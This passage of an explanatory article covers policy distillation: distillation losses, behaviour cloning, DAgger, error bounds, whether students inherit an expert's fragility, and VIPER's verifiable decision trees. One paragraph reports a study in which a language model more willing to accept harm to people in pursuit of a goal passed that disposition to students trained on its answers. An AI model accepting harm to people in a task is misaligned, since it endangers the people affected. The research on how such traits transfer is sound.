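# What a student policy can learn from an opaque expert agent

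## What does it mean to learn from an opaque expert?

Policy distillation is a machine learning technique that trains one decision-making program, the student, to reproduce the decisions of another, the expert. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The expert is usually a neural network, a calculation with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Even someone who has all the weights cannot tell from them why the expert makes one decision rather than another. The expert may also go wrong when a sensor reading is slightly off, or fail on tasks outside its training. Engineers train students on its decisions anyway, because the decisions are often good and easy to collect. It is harder to say whether the student also picks up the expert's faults, because that depends on what counts as a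 fault and what counts as picking it up.

### States, actions and policies

MountainCar, a standard practice problem, illustrates states, actions, rewards and returns. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a goal at the top of the right-hand slope. Its engine is too weak to climb straight there, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. At each step, the *state* is the car's position and velocity, and the possible *actions* are to push left, push right, or coast. The *reward* is −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal. The *return* is the total reward over one attempt, or episode, so a car that reaches the goal sooner has a higher return.

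A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) writes a policy as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

One policy for MountainCar fits on three lines. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a rule that computes three scores from the position x and the velocity v and takes the action with the highest score:

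- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

When the car is near the valley floor (x = −0.5) and moving right (v = 0.05), the scores are −1.45, 0.60 and 0.85, so the car pushes right. If the velocity is reversed, "push left" has the highest score, 1.63. A reader can work out by hand that the rule mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

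A neural network for the same task also turns two numbers into an action, but through thousands of multiplications. Someone with the weights could reproduce any single action without understanding how the network selects actions. Such a policy is *opaque*. An *expert*, which many papers call a teacher, is a trained agent whose actions serve as training targets for another policy, the *student*. A *demonstration* records states and the actions the expert took, or would take, in them.

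### What an expert can supply

At a minimum, an expert supplies the action it took. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle at a crossroads, where a bare demonstration contains only "turn right". If the expert is a network, it can also give its probabilities, such as 80% right and 20% left, from which the student can learn that the choice was not clear-cut.

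Besides action probabilities, many experts output an estimate of the return they will collect from a given state. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) gives training formulas in which the student matches both outputs. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) describes using the value estimates as part of a reward that the student tries to maximise.

An opaque expert agent can also label states that appear in no demonstration. Because it is a program, anyone who can run it can give it a new state and record the action it outputs. A human demonstrator might be willing to label a few hundred states this way, but a network can label millions. The network's opacity doesn't prevent this, because the student doesn't need the reasons for the actions.

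### The distillation loss

Training needs a number that measures how far the student is from the expert, so that each adjustment of the student's weights can reduce it. In its common form that number is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} D_{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad D_{KL} = \sum_a \pi_E(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_E(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}.$$

Here π_E is the expert, π_θ is the student, and θ is the student's weights. D is the set of states on which the two are compared, and |D| is the number of those states. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

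Suppose the student at the crossroads still gives each direction a probability of 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), about 0.19, and it falls to zero only when the student's probabilities equal the expert's. If the record contains only the expert's more probable action, "right", the term becomes −ln π_θ(right|s). This is 0.69 for the same student and reaches zero only when the student turns right every time, so the student ends up more certain than the expert. For actions that are single numbers, such as a steering angle, the squared difference between the two outputs can replace the divergence. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) uses this squared difference.

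The main variants differ in their choice of D. *Behaviour cloning* uses a fixed record of demonstrations without querying the expert further. In *student-driven distillation*, the student acts and the expert labels the states the student reaches. The formula includes neither rewards nor the expert's weights. A student can earn a high return without receiving a reward, provided it matches a good expert in the states that matter.

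### From Atari games to robots and language models

*Policy Distillation* (2015), a Google DeepMind paper by Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, gave the method its name. Training one network on another's outputs was already a known way to shrink image and speech models, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean had called it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2014). Rusu and colleagues applied it to agents that play Atari video games from screen pixels. Their experts were deep Q-networks, which output a "Q-value" for each action, meaning the return the network predicts if it takes that action. The student learned from a buffer of screens and Q-values recorded while the expert played.

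Rusu and colleagues compared three training targets on four games, with students the same size as the expert. On Breakout, a student that copied the raw Q-values reached 34% of the expert's score, one that copied only the best action reached 78%, and one that matched probabilities derived from the Q-values reached 95%. The student that copied Q-values scored low despite making only small errors, because in many states the best action leads by a margin so tiny that a small error can reverse the order. For the student that matched probabilities, a setting called temperature controlled how strongly small differences in Q-value affected those probabilities. For two actions with Q-values of 1.00 and 0.98, a temperature of 1 gives almost equal probabilities, while the temperature they chose, 0.01, gives the better action 88%.

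The students could be much smaller than their experts. Students with 25%, 7% and 4% as many weights as the expert averaged 108%, 102% and 84% of its score over ten games. Results varied widely by game; the smallest student reached 117% of the expert's score on Enduro but only 21% on Space Invaders. Distillation could also combine several experts into one student. A student trained on three single-game experts averaged 117% of their scores, while a network of the same design that learned the three games directly by reinforcement learning averaged 84%. A larger student trained on ten experts averaged 89%.

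Merging several experts into one policy is still a reason to distil. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained six separate skills for a humanoid robot, including climbing up, lying down and crawling, and distilled them into one policy that selects and links the skills itself. The robot climbed onto and off platforms 0.8 metres high, which is more than the length of its legs. In a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten language-model experts, in mathematics, coding and other domains, into a single student. It measures the divergence the other way, from student to expert, which mainly penalises the student for giving probability to continuations that the expert gives very little. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same procedure with twelve experts.

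### Three separate defects

People often call an expert "flawed" or "untrustworthy" without saying which of three things they mean.

A policy is *opaque* to a reader who cannot follow how it decides. There is no agreed measure of opacity. Kohler and colleagues start from the researcher Zachary Lipton's idea of "simulatability", which covers both how hard it is for a person to work out a single action by hand and how hard it is to read the whole policy. A policy can be easy in one sense and hard in the other. A decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in an action) with thousands of branches gives any one action after a few questions, yet a compact neural network may be easier to read as a whole. Instead of using human readers, Kohler and colleagues rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code and measure the code's running time and length.

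*Fragility* is a loss of return under small disturbances. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines it for disturbed observations. For each true state s, a set B(s) contains the permitted false readings, for instance all those within a sensor's margin of error. An adversary picks the reading from B(s) that lowers the policy's return most. The policy chooses its action from that reading, but the action takes effect in the true state. A policy is fragile if its return in this worst case is far below its ordinary return. In the game of Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21, attacks on the observations could reduce an undefended agent's score to −21.

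*Failure to generalise* is a loss of return on tasks absent from training. Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, tests for it by training an agent on 200 levels and then scoring it on the full range. The usual measure is the gap between training and test performance. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on this gap alone, since an agent that acts at random does equally badly in both and has a gap of zero.

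Fragility and failure to generalise are the easiest pair to confuse. A fragile policy fails on a familiar task when its observations are slightly wrong, while a policy that doesn't generalise fails on a task it never practised, even if its observations are perfect.

A policy can have any one of these defects without the other two, as three MountainCar policies show. The rule "push the way the car is moving" is readable, and it works in valleys of many shapes because every such push adds energy. But it is fragile, because an adversary who can flip the sign of the velocity reading while the car is slow can make the car brake and never build up a swing. A fixed timetable that pushes left for a set number of steps, then right for a set number, with one more swing than it needs, is also readable. False readings cannot affect it because it uses no readings, but it fails in a wider valley. Atari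 games are so predictable that an agent could similarly memorise sequences of moves, so Rusu and colleagues started their tests from positions reached by human players. The third policy is a huge network built to give the same action in every state as a policy with none of the defects. It is unreadable, but it behaves exactly as the original policy does, both under disturbance and on new tasks.

Trained systems show some of the same combinations. Decision trees are among the most readable models, but *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) and Vos and Verwer's *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) both found that ordinary ones are vulnerable to attack. These trees classify data rather than control agents, but a tree that picks actions has the same sharp thresholds. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, made neural policies far more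 robust without making them easier to read.

### What counts as inheriting

A student *inherits* a property from its expert only if it has the property because of that expert. If both are fragile, the student may not have inherited its fragility, since neural networks trained without special precautions tend to be fragile anyway. Researchers can test for inheritance by training the same student again, with an expert that lacks the property or with no expert, and checking whether the property weakens or disappears.

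Ojha, Li and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022). They trained an expert to give the same answer when an image's colours changed, and it did so 92.5% of the time. A student trained without an expert did so 71.3% of the time. When the same student was distilled from the expert on images with unaltered colours, it reached 82.1%, closing about half the gap. To check whether distillation from any expert would have the same effect, they repeated it with an expert that had no colour training, and the student scored considerably lower. A good part of the gain therefore came from the expert's colour training.

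Distillation had a weaker effect on whether students shared an expert's fault. Images altered to fool one expert fooled an independent student 44.2% of the time and students distilled from that expert 48–52% of the time. In another expert–student pair, images altered to fool an unrelated network fooled the distilled and independent students about equally, which suggests that the distilled student picked up the expert's particular weakness rather than becoming easier to fool in general. The effect disappeared when the expert was a transformer, whose design is quite different from the student's.

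A student's resemblance to the expert is weak evidence that it learned from that expert unless there is a control for comparison. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) reports that a language model trained on 200 records of another model at work became 1.36 points more similar to that model on one measure of its responses. It also became 0.81 points more similar to a third model that played no part in the training, because the training made its responses more fluent in general. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a stricter control, "random control distillation", which keeps the form of the training but removes the expert's information from the targets.

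The cleanest comparison varies only the property being studied. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one language model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. They then trained copies of the same student on each version's correct answers to the same science questions. In later tests, one student avoided harm 31% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting version and 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one.

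### Behaviour and mechanism

A policy's *behaviour* is what it does in each state, and its *mechanism* is how it computes the action. Return, fragility and generalisation are properties of behaviour. One could measure all three using a simulator of the task and a complete list of the policy's action probabilities in every state, without knowing what produced the list. Readability, size, speed and the cues a calculation relies on are properties of mechanism. For example, a lookup table could store the actions of the three-line MountainCar rule for every position and velocity the simulator can represent. The table would drive the car exactly as the rule does, but it would be far too large for a person to read.

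The distillation loss compares outputs, so it constrains the student's behaviour but not how the student produces it. A student with zero loss on every possible state would have the expert's return, its fragility and its failures on new tasks, but could still be readable where the expert was not. In practice, D covers a small part of the possible states. It may contain neither the disturbed readings that expose fragility nor the unfamiliar tasks that expose poor generalisation. Even a perfect match on D would then not determine how the student behaves in those cases.

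The student may still learn some of the expert's mechanism. Ojha and colleagues computed heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each network's classification of an image. In clearly more than half of the images, the distilled student's map was closer to the expert's than an independent student's map was. Heat maps are rough evidence of how a network computes its answers, and the loss would not have penalized a student for relying on other pixels as long as its answers matched the expert's.

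## How much of the expert do demonstrations pin down?

Demonstrations fix a student's behaviour only in the states they contain. Suppose an agent moves in four directions around a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and the expert's demonstrations pass through 40 of them. A student that copies all 40 moves could still do anything in the other 360 squares, so 4³⁶⁰ policies, more than 10²¹⁶, fit the demonstrations equally well. The student's architecture, initial weights and training procedure determine which of these policies it learns.

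Demonstrations tend to leave out the states a student reaches after a mistake, because a good expert seldom enters those states and so seldom shows how to recover from them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes students trained to play Super Mario Bros. from the moves of a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a student that ended up right against one had no example to follow and often stayed stuck there.

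### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

Behaviour cloning trains a student on a fixed record of the expert's episodes, much as an image classifier is trained on a fixed set of labelled images. But the student's actions determine which states it sees later, while a classifier's answers don't affect which image comes next. Once the student departs from the expert's path, its low training loss is no longer good evidence of how it will behave.

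More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues also trained a simple steering controller for the racing game Super Tux Kart on a human player's laps of a track that the kart could fall off. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because most laps were very similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes.

The standard bound on this damage has a short derivation. Let an episode last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let C be a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the student's average probability, over the steps of the expert's episodes, of choosing a different action from the expert. The probability of at least one mistake in an episode is then at most Tε, and a mistake can spoil at most T steps, so

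$$C(\pi_\theta) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost could be as high as 100, the cost of failing at every step. This can happen if a student always errs on the first step and never again, and that first error is irreversible. Its average error over the 100 steps is only 0.01, but it loses the whole episode.

Errors spread evenly over the episode do less damage, but they still compound. If the student has a 1% chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, it loses about 37 steps of a 100-step episode on average. At 0.1% per step, it loses about 4.9 steps of a 100-step episode and 18.8 of a 200-step one, so doubling the episode's length nearly quadruples the loss.

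A linear bound is possible if mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now imagine that the student controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the student one more step raises the expected cost by at most u times the probability that it disagrees with the expert in the state it has reached. It takes T such extensions to hand over the whole episode, so

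$$C(\pi_\theta) \le C(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon'.$$

With u = 1, ε′ = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 1. If a single mistake can ruin the episode, u is 100 and the bound is again 100.

The error rate ε measures the student's mistakes on states the expert visits, while ε′ measures its mistakes on states the student itself reaches. Cloning lowers ε but may leave ε′ much higher. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same contrast between quadratic and linear growth to agents built on language models.

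### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for lowering the student's error on its own states. It is the best-known form of student-driven distillation, and works as follows:

1. Record some of the expert's episodes and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
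4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new student on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the student that performs best in validation.

In the kart game, where each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples, the student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The expert can also control some randomly chosen steps in the early rounds. In the Mario game, halving the expert's share each round slightly increased the distance Mario travelled per stage, from 2,980 units without shared control to 3,030, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Ross and colleagues suggest that without shared control, early students fill the dataset with near-identical records of Mario stuck in one place.

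DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the students satisfies the linear bound, up to a constant. In that bound, ε′ becomes the lowest error that any single policy available to the student could achieve on all the collected states. A student too simple to copy the expert across those states therefore still has a high error. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have, so the theorem is only a guide for them.

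DAgger also needs an expert still available to label new states. If only recordings of the expert remain, one option is to train a substitute. In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted a generative model to fixed demonstrations and used it to score and correct a student's actions while the student practised. Their students outperformed strong baselines on six robot benchmarks. However, the substitute contains no information about the original expert beyond what is in the recordings, and Wan and colleagues warn that its scores can be poor far from the demonstrations.

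### When cloning is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic bound doesn't make cloning a bad choice for long tasks, as many researchers had concluded. The bound is correct, but it starts from the error per step and multiplies by T to get the chance of going wrong somewhere in the episode. Foster and colleagues worked with that chance directly. The student and a deterministic expert behave identically until their first disagreement, so the chance is the same whichever is in control. If a student departs from the expert in one episode out of 100, and a perfect episode earns 100 points, the student loses at most 1 point per episode on average, even if every departure forfeits the whole episode's reward.

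They then showed that cloning with the loss −ln π_θ, summed over the expert's recorded actions, keeps this chance small however long the episode is. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{return lost} \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent, and R is the range of possible returns. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the student loses at most 14% of R. T does not appear in the formula. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step can earn 1, then R equals T and the loss grows linearly. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on linear growth for all problems of this kind, even if it can query the expert.

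The result has conditions that distillation often breaks. The student must be able to represent the expert exactly, and a much smaller network may not. If it can't, the remaining error may again be multiplied by the episode's length. The student must also share its weights across time steps. With a separate policy for each step, ln |Π| grows with T, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can have the advantage again. Even shared weights may not keep the complexity constant. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) argues that longer training sequences expose the student to more varied histories and so increase the effective complexity of its policies. Finally, if the expert chooses its actions at random and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² whether or not the student can query the expert.

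In experiments, Foster and colleagues gave each student the same architecture as its expert and rescaled rewards so that longer episodes were not worth more. The students' losses did not grow with episode length in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, or in the Atari game BeamRider. But they did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

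Querying can also help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, but the right second move is easy to learn from wherever the first one leads. A student trained by cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, while one that can query the expert can make a poor first move and learn how to correct it.

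### Noisy experts and continuous actions

Two later results show how much the conclusion depends on the expert and the type of action. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose actions are sometimes replaced by noise, and a student that tries to match what the expert would do without the noise. If noise replaces 10% of actions, only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 is free of it. States late in a noise-free episode may therefore hardly appear in the demonstrations, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed for cloning grows exponentially with the episode length T. A student that acts for itself can go to those states and ask for labels there. The number of rounds it needs grows no faster than T², provided it knows how the noise works.

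Sriraman and colleagues tested this on language models that added 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. They corrupted the expert with a probability of 0.2 at each step, and after its first error they corrupted everything that followed. The student learned nothing from cloning, even with more than a million expert interactions, or from the usual form of student-driven distillation. With their own variant, it reached perfect accuracy. The main difference was that the student always wrote its most probable continuation during training instead of sampling one. It seems that student-driven training alone is not enough when the expert is noisy, and that how the student generates its states also matters.

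Foster and colleagues' argument relies on episodes in which the student and the expert agree exactly, but this almost never happens with continuous actions, such as steering angles or joint torques. The effect of a small difference then depends on whether the environment shrinks or amplifies it. If the difference grew by 10% per step, an error of 0.001 would reach almost 14 after 100 steps.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a student's error can grow exponentially even in a system that damps disturbances when left alone. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the student cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the demonstrations. Any smooth,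 deterministic student that does match them destabilises one of the two systems. This is a worst case, and cloning can still work well on long tasks with continuous actions, as it does in Walker2d.

The result also leaves some ways to avoid exponential error growth. One is action chunking, in which the student chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent this growth if the system is stable on its own. The student reacts less often to its own errors, which gives the system time to damp them.

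Simchowitz and colleagues showed that, in an unstable system, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the student's error in every case. Zhang and colleagues therefore add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data also show how the expert returns to its path. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this did about as well as more elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly. The student never has to query the expert, but the expert must be able to recover from small disturbances.

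### Whose states should the student train on?

Czarnecki and colleagues compared three ways of collecting the states used to train a student: letting the expert choose the moves, letting the student choose them, or choosing them uniformly at random. In all three, the student learned to match the expert's action probabilities in the states visited. They ran the comparison on 1,000 grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, with walls, rewards and penalties placed at random. One move in ten went in a random direction. The experts had learned by trial and error. The students were tables with a separate entry for each state, which removes any effect of network architecture.

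Student-driven distillation recovered the expert's full return fastest, needing on average about a third as many steps as expert-driven distillation and about a tenth as many as random moves. The advantage shrank as the expert's choices became more random, because a more random expert visits more states by itself. Expert-driven students matched the expert better only on the expert's own episodes. Random moves eventually gave the best match over the whole grid, but very slowly, and covering every state this way is impractical in a large environment.

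Czarnecki and colleagues also found a mathematical flaw in the usual student-driven update. Let τ be an episode the student generates and ℓ(τ) its total disagreement with the expert along the way. The natural objective is the average of ℓ(τ) over such episodes, and its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \ell(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(\tau)].$$

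The first part makes the student agree with the expert in the states the student visits. The second steers the student away from states where they disagree. The usual update keeps only the first part, so it ignores how the student's weights affect which states it visits.

The remaining update is generally not the gradient of any loss. If it were, component i of the update would change with weight j at the same rate as component j changes with weight i, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Czarnecki and colleagues calculated the difference between these two rates and showed that, in general, it isn't zero.

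In a finite environment, the update still converges to the expert if the student stores its policy as a table. Problems can arise when training also pursues rewards. Czarnecki and colleagues built a seven-state game in which the expert distinguishes two states that the student treats as one. The student's two weights circle a fixed point forever. Adding a reward at each step equal to the negative of the student's disagreement with the expert at the next step restores the missing part of the gradient and stops the cycling. They note that engineers often hide the problem by gradually shrinking the updates or stopping training early.

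### One expert, seven kinds of student

A recent robotics study shows the effects of both the training states and the student's design. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to defend an air-hockey goal while its view of the puck cut out for up to 400 milliseconds. The expert was a neural network with memory. Fan and Obst froze its weights after training, and the students learned only from its actions, without access to its internal state or the puck's true position.

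The first dataset contained 20,000 episodes with the expert in control. A pilot student trained on these alone saved 67.1% of shots, even with the puck always visible. After one round of DAgger, a student with the same design and random seed saved 98.7%. The extra round also added data, which may account for part of the gain, but the kart experiment suggests that more expert-controlled episodes would have helped less than the DAgger round did.

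Fan and Obst then trained seven student designs with the same expert, the same initial dataset and one DAgger round each. With the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, the expert saved 98.2% of shots. A student without memory saved 44.4%, one that saw its last ten observations saved 86.0%, and the five with a continuously updated memory all saved about 98%. The memoryless student's failure is weak evidence about gaps in the demonstrations, because that student lacked information that the expert used.

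The students with memory are more informative because they performed almost equally well in ordinary conditions. When Fan and Obst added random errors of about 5 millimetres to the puck's measured position, a student with a simple linear memory still saved 98.5% of shots, but one with a common nonlinear memory, a GRU, dropped from 96.8% to 92.9%. The expert saved 96.0%. Neither student had trained with such errors, and copying the expert's actions had not determined how they would respond. Each design had generated its own states in the DAgger round, so the difference could come from those states as well as from the type of memory.

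### What action probabilities add

At the crossroads where the expert turns right 80% of the time, each recorded action is one draw from the expert's probabilities. An observer would need about 250 visits to the same crossroads to estimate the 80% to within five percentage points. In a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so most states never occur twice. Seeing the expert's probabilities for a state directly gives the student information it could otherwise learn only by pooling many similar states.

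Probabilities also rank the actions the expert didn't take. A student can learn from them that going left was a reasonable alternative and reversing was not, a difference it can't learn from the record "right" alone. This helps explain why, in Rusu and colleagues' Breakout experiment, a student trained to match probabilities did better than one trained to copy the best action. If the expert puts all its probability on one action, the probabilities add nothing to the record of that action.

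The benefit depends on the loss. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that minimising the divergence from expert to student and minimising it from student to expert lead to the same solution if the student can match the expert exactly, but to different ones if it can't. Suppose an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the student can only represent a single steering angle with some spread around it. Minimising the divergence from expert to student favours an average of the two, which points the car at the obstacle, while minimising it from student to expert favours choosing one side.

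Wan and colleagues distinguish between having the expert score the student's action and having it supply a target for the student to match in student-driven distillation. From a score of 2%, the student can learn that the expert would rarely have taken the same action, but not what it would have done instead. The full set of probabilities also shows what the expert would have done, but not how much a wrong action would reduce the return. For that, the student would need something like the expert's value estimates.

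## Can an unreadable expert teach a readable student?

An expert's value estimates show how much reward a wrong action would lose, which is most useful to a student too small to copy every action. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used these estimates in a method called VIPER, which distils neural policies into decision trees. They wanted policies that a computer could prove things about, for example that a controller never lets a pole fall over.

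The questions in such a tree, like "is the ball's speed above 1.5?", form chains that each end at a leaf, which holds the action. A tree's size is usually its number of nodes, counting both questions and leaves, so a tree with one question has three nodes.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Let V_E(s) be the return the expert collects from state s onwards, and let Q_E(s, a) be the return if the agent takes action a in s and the expert takes over afterwards. VIPER gives each state the weight

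$$w(s) = V_E(s) - \min_a Q_E(s,a),$$

which is the cost of the worst single mistake in that state. In Pong, the weight is close to zero while the ball is moving away from the paddle, because there is time to correct any move. It is large when the ball is about to arrive and a wrong move would lose the point.

VIPER runs DAgger's loop but trains each new student differently. It samples a training set from all the labelled states collected so far, with probability proportional to each state's weight. It then fits a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one question at a time, choosing whichever best separates the actions.

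The weights require Q-values, but some experts output only action probabilities. For those experts, Bastani and colleagues use ln π_E(a|s) in place of Q_E(s, a). This assumes that the expert gives a low probability to actions that lead to low return.

To see what the weights gain, suppose again that the student controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the student one more step costs V_E(s) − Q_E(s, π_θ(s)) in the state it has reached. The expected sum of these costs over an episode is exactly the return the student loses. DAgger's bound replaces each of them with u, the most that a mistake could cost in any state, while the new bound keeps a separate weight for each state. Leaving out a term that hardly grows with T, the two are

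$$\text{DAgger: } C(\pi_\theta) \le C(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon', \qquad \text{weighted: } C(\pi_\theta) \le C(\pi_E) + T\varepsilon_w.$$

Here ε_w is the lowest average error that any available student could achieve on the collected states, with each error multiplied by the weight of its state.

Suppose that in a 100-step episode a mistake lowers the total reward by 100 in a few critical states and by 0.1 everywhere else. If a student is wrong in 5% of states but never in a critical one, DAgger's bound on the lost reward is 100 × 100 × 0.05 = 500, which is more than the student could lose in the whole episode. Weighting each mistake by the reward it loses gives a bound of 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The theorem behind this weighted bound assumes a convex loss, as DAgger's does. VIPER trains decision trees, which don't have a convex loss, so the theorem motivates VIPER's weights but doesn't cover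 VIPER.

### Why the closest copy can be the worse policy

Bastani and colleagues also built a small decision problem in which agreement with the expert is a misleading measure. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 19 squares, numbered −9 to 9, and has 30 steps. A side door at square −8 leads to a prize of 30. The right end has a prize of 29.5, and the left end has nothing. The expert walks left to square −8 and goes through the door.

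Suppose the student can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". "Always left" agrees with the expert in nine of its ten decisions, but it walks past the door and earns nothing. "Always right" agrees only at the last square, where there is no other way to go, and earns 29.5. Bastani and colleagues proved that as the corridor gets longer, the disagreement rate of "always left" shrinks towards zero, although it still loses the whole prize.

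Measuring the reward that the student's actions would lose ranks these two policies correctly, since "always left" loses 30 and "always right" loses 0.5. VIPER's weights rank them the wrong way round because they depend on the worst action available in a state, not the one the student would take. Trying to go through a door where there isn't one ends the episode with no reward, so every square from −8 to 8 has a weight of 30. VIPER therefore counts nine mistakes of weight 30 for "always right" and one for "always left". The weights can help a small tree get the critical states right, but they may not show that a different route from the expert's would suit it better.

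### What the proofs cover

Trees are easy to check because each leaf covers a box of states in which the policy takes the same action. If the state also changes according to linear formulas, a question such as "can the ball ever get past the paddle?" becomes a finite set of linear inequalities. A general-purpose solver can then either prove that the ball never gets past or find a case where it does. A neural network also divides the states into regions, but usually into far too many to check this way.

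The clearest example is a simplified Pong, with one paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other sides. The neural expert kept the ball in play for all 250 steps in each of 50 test games, and so did a distilled tree with 31 nodes. To prove that the tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues used the solver to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies from each new position, so the game never ends.

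The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the side of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The neural expert did not lose from that position, so distillation had introduced the fault. The fault had not appeared in 50 perfect games. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one question at the top that sends those states to a safer action. Making the paddle one unit longer also fixed the problem. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof assumes a frictionless ball with a minimum vertical speed.

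The second task was cart-pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. A tree with one question got the maximum score. The solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode. The proof also assumes that the pole starts almost upright, and it replaces the physics with a linear approximation.

A stronger property is stability, which means that the system settles back into its resting position after a small push. Neither the neural expert for cart-pole nor the tree distilled from it was stable, since the reward depended only on keeping the pole from falling. Bastani and colleagues therefore switched to a classical controller calculated from the equations of motion, which has its own stability guarantees near the upright position. They distilled this controller into a three-node tree with a linear formula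 at each leaf, and took 3.9 seconds to prove that the tree was stable for all states within 0.03 of rest in each coordinate. This proof also uses an approximation of the physics, though a more accurate one. The result is weak evidence about opaque experts, because the classical controller wasn't opaque.

The third task was Atari Pong. The expert was a deep Q-network that played from screen images, while the tree received seven numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball. A tree with 769 nodes won every game 21–0. For five random states, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far all seven numbers could change at once without changing the tree's action. The limits ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took less than three seconds to compute. For a neural policy trained on the same numbers, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the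 fifth after an hour. These results guarantee only that the tree's action stays the same within those limits around the five states, not that its return does.

In simplified Pong and the first cart-pole task, nobody had proved anything about the neural expert. The proofs were possible because the student was a tree, and a tree trained another way could have gone through the same checks. The expert contributed a policy good enough that its copy had the desired property or needed only a small repair.

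### Trees that only a computer can read

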